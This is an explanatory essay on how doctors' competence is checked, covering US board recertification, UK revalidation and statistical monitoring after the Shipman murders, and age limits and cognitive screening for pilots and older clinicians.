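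In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists whose certificates were time-limited with 34 whose certificates were not, at four hospitals for military veterans. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of care, which included cancer screening, blood pressure control and the use of recommended heart drugs.

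This is weaker evidence against MOC than it seems. Hayes and colleagues studied too few doctors to rule out fairly large differences on some measures. For example, the odds that a heart attack patient received beta-blockers could have been anywhere from 43 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher with a doctor who had a time-limited certificate than with an exempt doctor. The exempt doctors had also certified earlier, so any benefit from recertification would be hard to separate from the effects of age and training. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but this can't fully separate those effects because the certification date also determines who is exempt.

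Both studies also tested older versions of MOC, so they can't show whether answering questions every quarter, with immediate feedback, works better than studying for an exam once a decade.

### Do high scorers give better care?

The evidence that doctors' scores predict patients' outcomes is much stronger. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study described by ABIM (2025), researchers compared the first-year LKA scores of more than 4,000 hospitalists (doctors who mainly treat patients in hospital) with the outcomes of more than 260,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients aged 66 and over.

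Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. Patients of the top scorers were also 5 per cent less likely to return to hospital within a week of going home.

But the doctors treated these patients in the two years before they started the LKA, so the LKA cannot have caused the difference.

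High scorers also did better in other studies of the LKA. Among 7,089 internists working outside hospitals, 28.6 per cent of top scorers' patients received at least one of 25 tests or treatments of little value, compared with 31 per cent of low scorers' patients, according to ABIM. ABIM also reports that when a diabetes guideline recommended two groups of drugs for high-risk patients in 2019, endocrinologists with high scores increased their prescribing of one group over 30 per cent more than those with low scores, but their prescribing of the other group rose no faster. Most of the period studied also came before the LKA began.

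Scores on tests that doctors take much earlier in their careers also predict patients' results. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues found in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* that hospital patients with several high-risk illnesses were less likely to die if their doctors had scored higher on the US medical licensing exams. Doctors take these exams around the time of medical school and early training, so a score can remain informative about a doctor for years without a retest.

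Much of this research comes from the boards. Bradley Gray, the corresponding author of the hospitalist study, is a senior researcher at ABIM, which earns fees from the tests. But he also led and published the 2014 comparison, which found that the requirement had no detectable effect on hospital stays. Researchers outside ABIM have reached similar conclusions about scores. A team from the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada, which runs Canada's licensing exams, reviewed 44 studies covering more than a million doctors and found that better exam results generally went with better care.

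### Why a good test may improve nobody

A test can identify better doctors without improving any of them. Patients benefit only if something changes afterwards. Low scorers might study and improve, they might stop practising, or patients might switch to doctors who scored higher. Patients can't do much switching, because they can look up whether a doctor is certified but not the doctor's score.

Suppose, for illustration, that patients of the lowest-scoring quarter of doctors have four more deaths per 1,000 than other doctors' patients. If the board removed the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of doctors and their patients went to doctors outside the bottom quarter, there would be one fewer death for every 25,000 patients overall. If studying instead halved the gap for the whole bottom quarter, there would be one fewer for every 2,000.

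The very worst doctors may be much more dangerous than the rest of the bottom quarter, in which case removing them would save more lives. But ABIM removes very few doctors, and those it removes can often keep practising. Any benefit from MOC must therefore come mostly from what doctors learn.

It is also unclear how much learning would help low scorers' patients. Teaching low scorers should save lives if high scorers' patients do better because those doctors know more. But high scores may partly reflect diligence or quick thinking, in which case a low scorer could memorise the answers and treat patients as before.

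*Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a national survey of endocrinologists. In it, 95 per cent said they had learned something while answering the LKA's questions, and 53 per cent said they had changed their care of patients or planned to. But six of the seven authors work for ABIM, and nobody checked whether the doctors had changed their care.

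The boards have a better argument from psychology. People remember material longer if they have to recall it repeatedly than if they only reread it, and ABMS cites studies showing this in medical education. It also cites research in which doctors judged their own abilities poorly, and the weakest tended to overrate themselves the most. Doctors who choose their own courses may therefore skip the subjects they most need. These findings are a good reason to test doctors and tell them the results, but they don't show that doctors should lose certification for doing badly.

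Frequent questions can also correct outdated knowledge sooner than an exam every ten years. During the Zika outbreak, the obstetrics board used its question programme to send doctors information about the virus and check that they had understood it.

The boards could measure the effect of such questions by sending some on a new guideline to a random half of their doctors first, then comparing what the two halves prescribe over the following months. If the first group changed its prescribing sooner, the questions would be the most likely cause. In 2024 the ABMS research foundation began paying outside researchers to evaluate the programmes, but nearly all the existing evidence predates the current format.

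### Is it worth the cost?

Critics of MOC object above all to the time it takes. Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi (2015) estimated in *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* that the 2015 version of MOC would cost $5.7 billion over ten years. Only $561 million of this was fees, and the rest was the value of 32.7 million hours of doctors' time. The average cost was $23,607 per doctor, but they had no precise figures for how long doctors spend on MOC, and the plausible range was about $5,400 to $66,400.

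Even so, the programme could pay for itself. Sandhu and colleagues put the cost for a general internist at $16,725 over ten years, or about $1,670 a year. In the 2014 comparison, each doctor who had to recertify had about 88 Medicare patients. If MOC saved $167 a year on each patient, it would save about $14,700 a year per doctor, almost nine times the cost.

That calculation depends on one result from the early 2000s, which may not apply to the current programme. It still shows why the small difference in spending matters more to the case for MOC than its size suggests. It also helps explain the doctors' anger, because they give up their time while most of the savings go to insurers and taxpayers.

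Some critics think money drives the programme. Fisher and Schloss report that ABIM moved $55 million from doctors' fees to its charitable foundation between 1989 and 1999, and that the foundation bought a $2.3 million apartment in 2007. These are reasonable grounds for distrusting ABIM's finances, but they do not show whether the tests help patients.

Fisher and Schloss also point out that airline pilots' certificates do not expire. This is an odd comparison for opponents of recertification, because captains still face an examiner every year, while specialists who take the traditional exam do so once a decade.

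### Why are older doctors exempt?

The exemption is the hardest part of MOC to defend. Hudes (2026) argues in *Did ABIM MOC reform actually fix the problem for physicians?* that doctors' knowledge either decays enough to require testing or does not. If it does, ABIM has exempted the doctors who trained longest ago. Some research on years in practice suggests these doctors are more likely to follow outdated standards.

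ABIM could answer that it had promised these doctors lifelong certificates. That is a fair reason not to revoke the certificates, but the promise does not reduce patients' risk from outdated treatment. Exempt doctors can take the LKA voluntarily, though past experience with voluntary recertification suggests that few will. In a survey cited by ABMS, three-quarters of paediatricians with lifelong certificates said MOC was necessary for keeping up to date, but only 28 per cent of the general paediatricians surveyed were willing to do it themselves.

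The problem is shrinking as these doctors retire. Someone who certified in 1989 at the age of 30 would now be about 67.

### How voluntary is it?

The boards say certification is voluntary and that hospitals and insurers decide whether to require it. In a 2018 survey of hospital staff who check doctors' credentials, 71 per cent said their hospital required certification and 40 per cent said it required MOC. More than 40 per cent said their hospital allowed exceptions. A doctor whose hospital requires MOC has little choice, but many hospitals are more flexible than critics imply.

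The public seems to want some kind of check. In another 2018 survey, which ABMS commissioned, 95 per cent of 1,792 people thought doctors should have to show that they are up to date. Few patients would object to that general idea, so the result doesn't mean they want this particular programme.

Doctors who want an alternative can join the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), which the cardiologist Paul Teirstein founded in response to the 2014 changes. It recertifies doctors based on continuing education, with no exam. By December 2025 it had more than 15,000 members, according to its newsletter, *The Monthly Dose* (Francisco, 2025). By comparison, ABIM has certified nearly 300,000 practising doctors. Some insurers and hospitals accept NBPAS certification.

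The established boards reply that attending courses does not show that a doctor has learned anything, so a certificate based only on attendance should not count as certification. This is a fair criticism of NBPAS as a test of knowledge. But the boards have not shown that their own requirement produces better care than continuing education alone, and hospitals would need to know this to choose between the two.

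State politicians have also joined the dispute. In 2025 NBPAS supported a Texas bill that would have let all its members advertise themselves as board certified. ABMS lobbied against the bill, which did not become law.

### The fight in court

Doctors have repeatedly asked courts to treat MOC as an abuse of monopoly power. They mainly argue that certification and MOC are separate products, and that the boards illegally "tie" them by making doctors buy MOC to keep the certification they already have. This argument fails if MOC is part of certification, because tying requires two separate products.

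Judges have so far rejected the argument. In *Kenney v. American Bd. of Internal Medicine* (2019), the court dismissed a suit by four internists who also accused ABIM of charging inflated prices and persuading employers to require certification, according to *Federal Court Dismisses Medical Certification Suit* (2019). In October 2023, another court dismissed a tying claim against the psychiatry and neurology board but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, according to Shearman & Sterling's *ABPN Wins Dismissal Of Antitrust Challenge To Professional Certification Program*.

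A newer case has gone further, but it concerns a different rule. ABIM normally lets trainees sit its certification exam only if an ABIM-certified doctor runs their training programme. In December 2025 the American Osteopathic Association (AOA) sued because the policy excludes programme directors who hold only AOA certification. Osteopathic doctors train in a separate branch of American medical schools but hold full medical licences.

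ABIM argued that monopoly law does not apply to a professional body's decisions about its own standards. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court in its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) that no such exemption exists. The following month, the judge let the monopoly claim proceed and dismissed three others, including a tying claim, which the plaintiffs may file again. AOA's *ABIM Lawsuit* (2025), a page the association has since updated, acknowledges that the judge has not decided whether ABIM broke the law.

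Both sides must now exchange evidence. If the association proves that ABIM has monopoly power over certification in internal medicine, doctors who object to MOC may find it easier to bring new cases. But a court could strike down the rule on programme directors without changing any recertification requirement.

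## Has UK revalidation done what the Shipman Inquiry wanted?

Revalidation, which began in December 2012, relies on British doctors' annual appraisals rather than a recurring exam like the American one. The GMC had planned a less demanding version, but a public inquiry rejected it after investigating Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) who had murdered patients for more than 20 years.

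### The checks that Shipman passed

In 1976 a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions to get pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. The GMC sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. The next year he joined a practice in Hyde, near Manchester, and from 1992 he was the only doctor at his own surgery there. He killed most of his victims by injecting them with an opioid, often in their homes, and then certified the deaths as natural.

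If the family wanted a cremation, a second doctor had to sign a form confirming the cause of death. Doctors at the nearby Brooke Practice signed Shipman's forms until the number of deaths began to worry them, and in March 1998 one of them told the coroner. The police found no substance in her concerns, and Shipman killed three more patients, according to the Shipman Inquiry. His crimes were discovered that summer only because a victim's daughter, a solicitor, realised that her mother's will was forged.

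A jury convicted Shipman of 15 murders in 2000. The inquiry, led by the judge Dame Janet Smith, identified 215 victims and later put the likely total at about 250.

### What Dame Janet asked for

Under the GMC's first plan, due to start in April 2005, most doctors would have kept their licences by completing five annual appraisals and having their employer confirm that there were no serious concerns about them. An appraisal was a supportive talk with a colleague, with no standard that a doctor could fail. Dame Janet's Fifth Report, published in December 2004, found that this method would not detect poorly performing doctors (Lakhani, *A way forward*, BMJ, 2005). A minister told Parliament that the government had postponed the launch until the GMC could answer her doubts (Hansard, 2005).

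Above all, Dame Janet wanted revalidation to evaluate each doctor's fitness to practise, as the Medical Act already required. The UK Government's *Safeguarding Patients* (2007) lists her other recommendations. She wanted a clear decision on whether appraisal was meant to help doctors learn or to judge them. If it was to judge them, she said, it had to be "toughened up", with trained and tested appraisers, a standard for passing, and facts that the local health authority had supplied and could verify. She also wanted a national system to monitor the death rates of GPs' patients.

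The government agreed that revalidation should evaluate fitness to practise and that appraisal should be partly a judgement, but it took nearly six more years to start the scheme. By then it had dropped a plan, closer to the American system, for the medical royal colleges to recertify specialists and GPs against the colleges' own standards.

### How the scheme works

Over five years a doctor must gather six kinds of supporting information. *Certified … now what?* lists them as continuing education, quality improvement work, significant events, feedback from colleagues, feedback from patients, and complaints and compliments. Once a year the doctor discusses this material with an appraiser, usually another doctor, and they agree a development plan for the doctor.

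The results go to a responsible officer, a senior doctor whom each hospital or other healthcare organisation must appoint. The responsible officer also looks at what the organisation knows from complaints, incidents and investigations. Usually every five years, the officer does one of three things:

- recommends that the GMC revalidate the doctor
- recommends deferring the decision, because evidence is missing or a local investigation is still going on
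- reports that the doctor has not engaged with the process

*Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* points out that the officer cannot recommend deferring or refusing a doctor's revalidation for poor performance. An officer who thinks a doctor is unsafe has to deal with the problem locally or refer the doctor to the GMC's separate fitness-to-practise procedures, and can do either at any time.

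*Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (Archer, Cameron and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of the scheme, shows how far revalidation departed in practice from Dame Janet's proposals. The researchers surveyed 26,171 licensed doctors in 2015, roughly one in nine of the total.

| Dame Janet's recommendation | What doctors got |
|---|---|
| A clear purpose for appraisal | Doctors and patient groups still confused about the purpose |
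| A standard by which doctors pass or fail | No failing grade for performance |
| GPs appraised by GPs from another area | 36 per cent of surveyed doctors had chosen their own appraiser (90 per cent in Wales, 8 per cent in Scotland) |
| Verifiable information from the health authority | A portfolio that doctors mostly assemble themselves |
| National monitoring of GPs' death rates | A database that the government soon thought might have limited use on its own |

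Some appraisers also resist the role of judge. One told Archer and colleagues about deliberately skipping the official warning that appraisers must report concerns to the GMC, because doctors become less open when they feel interrogated. Dame Janet wanted the government to settle this conflict.

### What the evaluations found

For the first big review of revalidation, Sir Keith Pearson, who chaired the GMC's own advisory board on the scheme, collected the views of people involved in it during 2016 and looked at existing research. He concluded that revalidation had "settled well" and needed no major overhaul, according to National Health Executive's *Revalidation ‘settling well’ but GMC urged to cut burden on doctors* (2017). He also found that doctors received too little feedback from patients, some of whom feared that criticism would harm their care, according to Healthwatch England's *Our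 response to General Medical Council’s report on doctors revalidation checks* (2017). MDDUS's *Action plan to improve revalidation* (2017) reported that the GMC promised clearer guidance and better arrangements for doctors who work in several places.

Pearson relied heavily on the opinions of people who ran or underwent revalidation. Archer and colleagues used a wider range of evidence, although the GMC also paid for their work. Over almost three years they analysed GMC records on nearly 281,000 doctors, ran eight surveys with more than 85,000 responses, recorded 44 appraisals and interviewed about 150 people.

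They found that the scheme reached most doctors. Of those who had ever been appraised, 95 per cent had been appraised in the past year. Coverage was weakest among locums, who fill temporary posts and may be the doctors employers know least. Only 70 per cent of locums had ever been appraised, compared with 98 per cent of GPs.

It is much less clear whether appraisal made doctors better. In the survey, 42 per cent said they had changed something after their latest appraisal. One surgeon reported altering a technique and reducing blood loss, but most changes concerned knowledge and skills, often just the choice of courses. Nobody checked these accounts against patients' results. The scheme also covered every licensed doctor, so researchers had no exempt group for comparison, like the one that allowed a fairer test of the American requirement.

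The appraisers who answered the survey had appraised 30,536 doctors in a year. They formally passed on concerns about 528 of them (1.7 per cent) and noticed lesser concerns about another 1,592, most of which they said they resolved during the appraisal. Many of these concerns involved health or working conditions. Nobody can calculate what proportion of unsafe doctors the appraisers identified without knowing how many they missed.

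Employers' referrals to the GMC's fitness-to-practise procedures also do not show whether revalidation has done what the Inquiry wanted. They rose between 2009 and 2012, then returned to their earlier level. Archer and colleagues found no sign that early help for struggling doctors had reduced referrals. Referrals are an ambiguous measure in any case, because a scheme that uncovered more unsafe doctors would increase them.

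### Who gets deferred, and who loses a licence?

By the end of November 2017, the GMC had revalidated 184,101 doctors. It had made 42,561 deferrals because of missing evidence, 26 times as many as the 1,636 it made because a known concern was under local investigation or a similar process.

Most deferrals are probably weak evidence of whether a doctor is safe. After adjusting for age and other characteristics, the odds of deferral were 3.4 times as high for doctors in training as for qualified specialists. This is partly because trainees' revalidation dates move when their training is extended. Women had higher odds than men, and some said it was hard to prepare for an appraisal after maternity leave. Archer and colleagues suggested a separate category for such routine delays.

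A more troubling difference is that Black doctors had 1.7 times the odds of deferral that white doctors had, and 1.8 times the odds of deferral because of a local process. It is unclear from these figures whether the local processes were fair, but a scheme that depends on local judgement will reproduce any bias in it.

The GMC had also withdrawn 3,840 licences from doctors who failed to engage with revalidation, equal to about 1.6 per cent of doctors then subject to it, so the GMC does enforce the requirement. But responsible officers had made only 594 approved reports of non-engagement, which suggests that most doctors who lost their licences had no responsible officer, perhaps because they worked abroad or had stopped practising.

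Others gave up their licences or retired. Some older doctors told Archer and colleagues that revalidation had influenced their decision. A specialist in occupational medicine thought it had improved the field by driving out colleagues who could not meet the requirements. These were individual impressions, and whether such departures help or harm patients depends on how good the doctors were.

### Would an appraiser have suspected Shipman?

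Many of Shipman's patients liked and trusted him, so their feedback would probably have been excellent. He could have attended courses and written thoughtful reflections for his portfolio without disclosing the murders. A psychiatrist in the survey thought he "would have ticked all the boxes". Of all the doctors surveyed, 46 per cent thought revalidation would not identify doctors in difficulty any earlier, and 23 per cent disagreed.

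The responsible officer would have had a better chance of catching Shipman. In 1998 the worried doctor at the Brooke Practice went to the coroner. Under today's system she could also have gone to the responsible officer, a named senior doctor with a legal duty to monitor Shipman's fitness to practise. The officer could have looked at his prescribing and the complaints against him, and asked a GMC adviser what to do. The officer might still have believed Shipman, as the police did, but would have had more medical knowledge to draw on when questioning him. This protection operates all year and depends little on the five-yearly revalidation decision.

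### Could death rates have exposed him?

Statisticians have tested Dame Janet's other idea on Shipman's own figures. They compared the deaths among his patients with the number expected, and added up the excess over time. In one common method, the cumulative sum chart, each year's result changes a doctor's running score by:

O × ln(R) - (R - 1) × E

Here O is the number of deaths, E is the number expected, and R is the factor of increase the analyst is looking for, such as 1.5 for a 50% rise. If the score falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, so that low death counts in earlier years cannot offset a later rise. A score above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

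Suppose a hypothetical GP would normally have 20 patient deaths a year but murders ten more patients every year. With R set at 1.5 and a threshold of 4.6, the score would rise by about 2.2 a year and trigger the alarm at the end of the third year, after 30 murders. A GP who looks after a nursing home and has 30 patient deaths a year, all natural, would trigger it at the same time if the expected number of deaths did not allow for the home.

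Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a related method to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The method could have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors they compared him with. An alarm in 1985 would have saved a great many lives, but 1997 was only a year before his arrest.

In *Following Shipman* (2003), Paul Aylin and colleagues examined deaths among the patients of 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999 to see how many innocent doctors would set off an alarm. Shipman was one of 33 GPs who crossed the threshold, according to the news report *Shipman repeat*. Poor data, or large numbers of patients in nursing homes and hospices, probably explained most of the other 32. A stricter threshold flagged Shipman and 11 others.

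Even those figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers knew that the sample contained a mass murderer. If the method were used on 30,000 GPs elsewhere and flagged them at the same rate as Shipman's innocent colleagues, about 950 would come under suspicion at the looser threshold and 330 at the stricter one, and quite possibly none of them would be a murderer.

The charts could also miss a killer. Later modelling suggested that over three years they would reliably detect only someone who killed about ten patients a year in their homes, as Shipman did in mid-career. In a Northern Irish pilot, more than a fifth of practices merged or split within five years and dropped out of the monitoring.

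The false alarms would be tolerable if each led only to a discreet review of the records of patients who had died, which is roughly what Dame Janet proposed. They would be much more harmful if each led to a doctor's suspension. The investigators would also have to be competent, since the police received a specific warning about Shipman in 1998 and did not stop him.

A more direct remedy is to examine each death. Since September 2024, independent doctors called medical examiners have had to review every death in England and Wales that a coroner does not investigate. Shipman relied on nobody questioning his account of how a patient died, and a medical examiner could question such an account after the first suspicious death rather than after many.

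### A surgeon whose colleagues had complained

The case of Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the West Midlands, is a harder test of the system because there were living patients and worried colleagues. He operated on people who did not need surgery, and he gave some cancer patients mastectomies that left breast tissue behind. Colleagues raised concerns from 2003, but his NHS employer did not stop him operating until 2011. He also worked in private hospitals. In 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding patients, and he is serving a 20-year sentence.

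Paterson stopped work before revalidation began. Death rates would not have exposed him quickly, because an unnecessary operation rarely kills and a cancer can take years to return. His patients often found him charming and had no way of knowing that their operations were wrong, so their feedback might have been as good as Shipman's.

An appraiser who saw his full record might have done better. Doctors' appraisals must now cover all their work, including private practice, and a responsible officer who followed the rules would have had to consider his colleagues' complaints. But his managers already knew about many of those complaints and let him carry on, and fuller appraisals do little good if the people who read them do not act.

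Information about private work is another weak point. The responsible officer usually works for the doctor's main employer and depends on other hospitals to share what they know. The public inquiry into Paterson's crimes, which reported in 2020, recommended a single national record of each consultant's practice across the NHS and private hospitals. With such a record, a manager could have compared how often Paterson and other surgeons operated for the same diagnosis.

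### Was it ever meant to catch criminals?

Defenders of revalidation say that critics are wrong to judge it by the Shipman case, because very few doctors are murderers and many could improve. Before the scheme began, the medical register recorded only the qualification a doctor had once obtained, as the GMC's then chief executive told the Gosport Independent Panel. Now nearly every doctor has a regular conversation about their work, and someone is legally responsible for acting on concerns. The GMC argued in its reply to Archer and colleagues that regular appraisals help address problems locally.

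Dame Janet's own views support part of this defence. According to the BMJ feature *The path to safer patients*, she did not believe that better GMC procedures would have prevented Shipman's later crimes, and she accepted that no system could keep patients completely safe. It would be unfair to call revalidation a failure just because a clever murderer could pass it.

The defence is weaker when it comes to incompetent doctors, whom Dame Janet did expect revalidation to find. Pearson (2017), in *I hear and share doctors concerns about revalidation*, still described its primary function as assuring patients that doctors are safe and good at their jobs. The process gives patients little basis for that assurance, because nobody tests a doctor's knowledge or has to watch the doctor work, and poor performance is not a ground for refusing revalidation.

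Stricter appraisals would discourage doctors from describing their own mistakes, which the scheme depends on. In a survey by the magazine Pulse, more than half of GPs said they had changed how they wrote reflections for their appraisals, or stopped writing them, after the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor struck off after a child's death. It may be better to keep appraisal for learning and give responsible officers independent evidence, such as prescribing data, outcomes and direct observation of doctors who cause concern. They could then look for dangerous doctors without relying on what those doctors disclose.

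## Should authority end, or be tested, at a fixed age?

Airline pilots take tests far more often than doctors do, yet only pilots have to stop flying for airlines at a set age, which is 65 in most countries, even if they have recently passed a simulator check. American doctors have no general age limit, but several American hospitals test doctors from about the age of 70 before renewing their privileges. One of them is Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut. When it began testing its older clinicians, the oldest was 92. A federal court is due to hold a trial on whether such testing is legal.

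### Why pilots stop at 65

ICAO sets the age limit for international airline flights with more than one pilot, and raised it from 60 to 65 in 2006. ICAO (2025) surveyed its 193 member countries, and 65 of them described their rules for these flights. Of those, 59 set the limit at age 65 and three had no limit. For domestic flights, nine of 63 countries let pilots continue past age 65.

ICAO justifies having an age limit by saying that illness becomes more likely with age, physical and mental abilities decline, and fatigue and sleep disorders add to the risk.

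Sudden illness is probably the weakest of these reasons while airliners have two pilots. The incapacitation rate for British male pilots in their 60s was 1.2 per cent a year, but this was based on very few cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.5 per cent. Even that is below the 2.8 per cent that a two-pilot crew could tolerate, according to the FAA researchers' figures.

Mental decline is a better reason for a fixed retirement age, because a colleague may not notice that a pilot's judgement has slightly worsened. Some countries told ICAO that poorer thinking and slower reactions were a bigger risk than physical disease. They also said training and flight checks can reveal medical problems, which is an argument for testing older pilots instead of retiring them.

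ICAO concluded that accident and incident data were too limited for an evidence-based decision about the age limit for pilots. It found that accidents are too rare to analyse easily, that some countries do not link incidents to pilots' ages, and that aviation doctors often cannot see the reports.

Better records would still be hard to interpret. Pilots still flying at 64 have passed decades of checks and medical examinations, while many in poor health have already left. They also have more experience than younger pilots, which could hide the effects of ageing. A low accident rate at 64 would therefore not prove that most pilots could safely continue to 67.

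### The airlines' proposal to raise the limit to 67

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, proposed an age limit of 67 for pilots at ICAO's Assembly in October 2025. It argued that people now stay healthy for longer and that the change would not affect safety, according to FLYING's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age*. New Zealand supported the change as a way to ease staff shortages, and Japan supported it with safeguards such as extra medical examinations.

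India wanted more research on health, fatigue and mental decline. China also asked for more data, and Iran opposed the proposal outright. The international federation of pilots' unions objected that IATA wanted to raise the age limit first and collect the safety data afterwards.

The Assembly did not accept the proposal, but it backed more data collection. Both sides presented this as a success. ALPA, the North American pilots' union, said in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025) that ICAO had "soundly rejected" the proposal. IATA's Reynaert (2025), in *A Reflection on the Outcomes of ICAO’s 42nd Assembly*, emphasised the broad support for studying whether a higher limit was feasible.

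Both sides have interests besides safety. Airlines want to keep experienced captains during a shortage, and each captain who retires creates an opening for a younger pilot. The unions are right that evidence should come before the rules change, but pilots who must stop at 65 produce no evidence about flying at 66, so strictly requiring it first could keep the limit in place forever. The nine countries with higher domestic limits could provide evidence by following the same pilots through their 60s and publishing their simulator results, medical findings and incidents.

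A big practical advantage of a fixed age limit is that it works even where medical examiners are scarce or poorly trained. Passengers on international flights depend on examinations in many countries, and ICAO found that these countries lack common procedures and definitions.

A fixed age limit has the disadvantage of removing everyone who reaches it. If 5 per cent of pilots turning 65 were unsafe, the limit would end the careers of 19 safe pilots for every unsafe one.

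### Do older doctors have worse results?

Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) studied 736,537 hospital stays by older Americans on Medicare. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* states that, within the same hospital, patients of older doctors were more likely to die than patients of younger ones, unless the doctors treated large numbers of patients. The Hospitalist reported that age was not associated with deaths within 30 days for doctors aged 60 or over with more than 201 admissions a year.

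Busy older doctors may stay sharp because they practise more, or doctors may cut back their work when their health starts to fail. Either way, a hospital that looked only at age would miss the useful information in a doctor's caseload. The extra deaths may also reflect outdated knowledge more than ageing.

The results of the review by Heybati and colleagues, which covered 7.3 million patients, favoured older doctors in surgery but younger doctors in other care. Some of its studies also linked younger surgeons to more complications. Only three of the 17 studies covered care outside surgery, so the evidence against older doctors there is limited.

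The review also contains little about doctors in their 70s. The cut-off for "older" ranged from 45 to 65 in the studies of surgeons and from 50 to 60 in the studies of other doctors. A hospital cannot use a comparison of surgeons above and below 50 to decide what to do about a 78-year-old.

Another review, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, combined ten studies of about 1.7 million patients and found that the death rate was 14 per cent higher among patients of older surgeons than among patients of middle-aged ones (plausible range 2 to 28 per cent). Major complications did not differ significantly. These results may be consistent with the finding that older surgeons do better than younger ones, since surgeons could improve until middle age and then decline a little.

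Reviews of doctors' work have found problems more often among the oldest. In an Ontario programme described in *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* (2022), assessors found gross deficiencies in the practice of 9 per cent of doctors aged 49 or younger, 16 per cent of those aged 50 to 74 and 22 per cent of those over 75. At those rates, forcing all doctors to retire at 75 would remove three or four without gross deficiencies for every one with them.

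### What Yale found when it tested its older clinicians

Since March 2016, Yale New Haven Hospital has required clinicians aged 70 or over to take an eye examination and cognitive tests when they apply for privileges or renew them, normally every two years. The policy covers doctors, dentists, podiatrists and some other clinicians.

The mental screening consists of 16 short tests of abilities such as concentration, working memory and speed under pressure, and takes 50 to 90 minutes. Yale keeps the tests secret so that nobody can prepare for them. One neuropsychologist grades them all, and clinicians who do poorly may have a longer assessment. A committee that includes a geriatrician and the head of the clinician's department then makes a recommendation.

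Leo Cooney and Thomas Balcezak of the hospital published the results for the first 141 clinicians in *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (2020). They reported that 18 had deficits that could impair their ability to practise.

| Result | Clinicians | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81 (57.4%) | Normal renewal, new test after two years |
| Slightly below normal, or weak in one or two abilities | 34 (24.1%) | Renewal, new test after one year |
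| Unable to practise independently | 18 (12.7%) | Six retired and 12 accepted close supervision |

Half of the 18 clinicians were 80 or older. None had a record of performance problems, according to The Hospitalist. The tests may have found dangerous clinicians whom the hospital's ordinary reviews had missed. Or these clinicians may have been coping well enough at work, and the tests measured something that made little difference to their patients. Yale would need to compare the quality of their work with their colleagues' to find out.

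Fourteen clinicians who did badly on the first tests took the longer assessment, and Yale renewed the privileges of eight. These are probably the eight people missing from the table. If so, 26 clinicians did badly on the first tests, and 12 of them retired or accepted supervision without taking the longer assessment. Some of those 12 might also have passed it.

### Why most people who fail a screening test may be fit

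Suppose a hospital screens 2,000 older clinicians and 5 per cent of them are impaired. The test has a sensitivity of 85 per cent, so it detects 85 of the 100 impaired clinicians. Its specificity, the share of fit clinicians who pass, is 90 per cent.

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Fit | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 275 | 1,725 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 275 people who fail are impaired, or about 31 per cent. Fit clinicians outnumber impaired ones by 19 to one, so even a fairly low error rate among them produces most of the failures. If p is the share of clinicians who are impaired, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the chance that someone who fails is impaired is:

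p × s / [p × s + (1 - p) × (1 - c)]

The answer depends heavily on how common impairment is. One estimate in *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* is that as many as 28 per cent of US doctors aged 70 and over with active licences have mild cognitive impairment or dementia, although mild impairment does not necessarily make a doctor unsafe.

| Share of clinicians who are impaired | Chance that someone who fails is impaired |
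|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 13% (close to Yale's result) | 56% |
| 28% | 77% |

The same effect probably explains why Yale cleared more than half of the people it assessed further. Two doctors wrote in an editorial on the results that the false-positive rate could be as high as 57 per cent (eight out of 14). But that is the share of reassessed people whom Yale cleared. Those eight were only about 7 per cent of all the clinicians Yale judged fit.

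A hospital should therefore give anyone who fails the screening test a second assessment before deciding whether to end their privileges. Suppose the second assessment catches 90 per cent of impaired people and clears 95 per cent of fit ones. Of the 275 clinicians who failed the first test, about 77 impaired and ten fit ones would fail again, so almost nine in ten of those who failed both would be impaired.

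However, a second stage would wrongly clear about eight impaired clinicians, besides the 15 who passed the first test, so nearly a quarter of the impaired group would keep working. The hospital could reduce the danger by supervising people while they wait and retesting them sooner if doubts remain.

The calculation also assumes that errors at the two stages are independent. Anxiety that makes a doctor do badly on one set of memory puzzles may do the same on the next. The neurologist Jeffrey Saver suggested following up intermediate results with an assessment of clinical performance, perhaps by watching the doctor work, and, for surgeons, a test of fine hand movements.

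### When can age stand in for ability?

In February 2020, a month after the results appeared, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law, sued the hospital. Its complaint, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Yale New Haven Hospital, Inc* (2020), centres on Irwin Nash, a doctor at Yale's medical school who needed hospital privileges for his post. Nash had passed the tests, but the EEOC argues that the hospital still harmed him by singling him out because of his age. The agency wants the court to end the policy and award damages.

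The case depends on two laws. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act generally bars employers from treating people worse because they are older, but makes an exception when age is a genuine requirement of the job. An employer can usually rely on this exception for safety reasons if nearly everyone above a certain age would be unsafe in the job, or if assessing people individually is impractical. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to require medical examinations only if the examinations are related to the job and necessary for the business.

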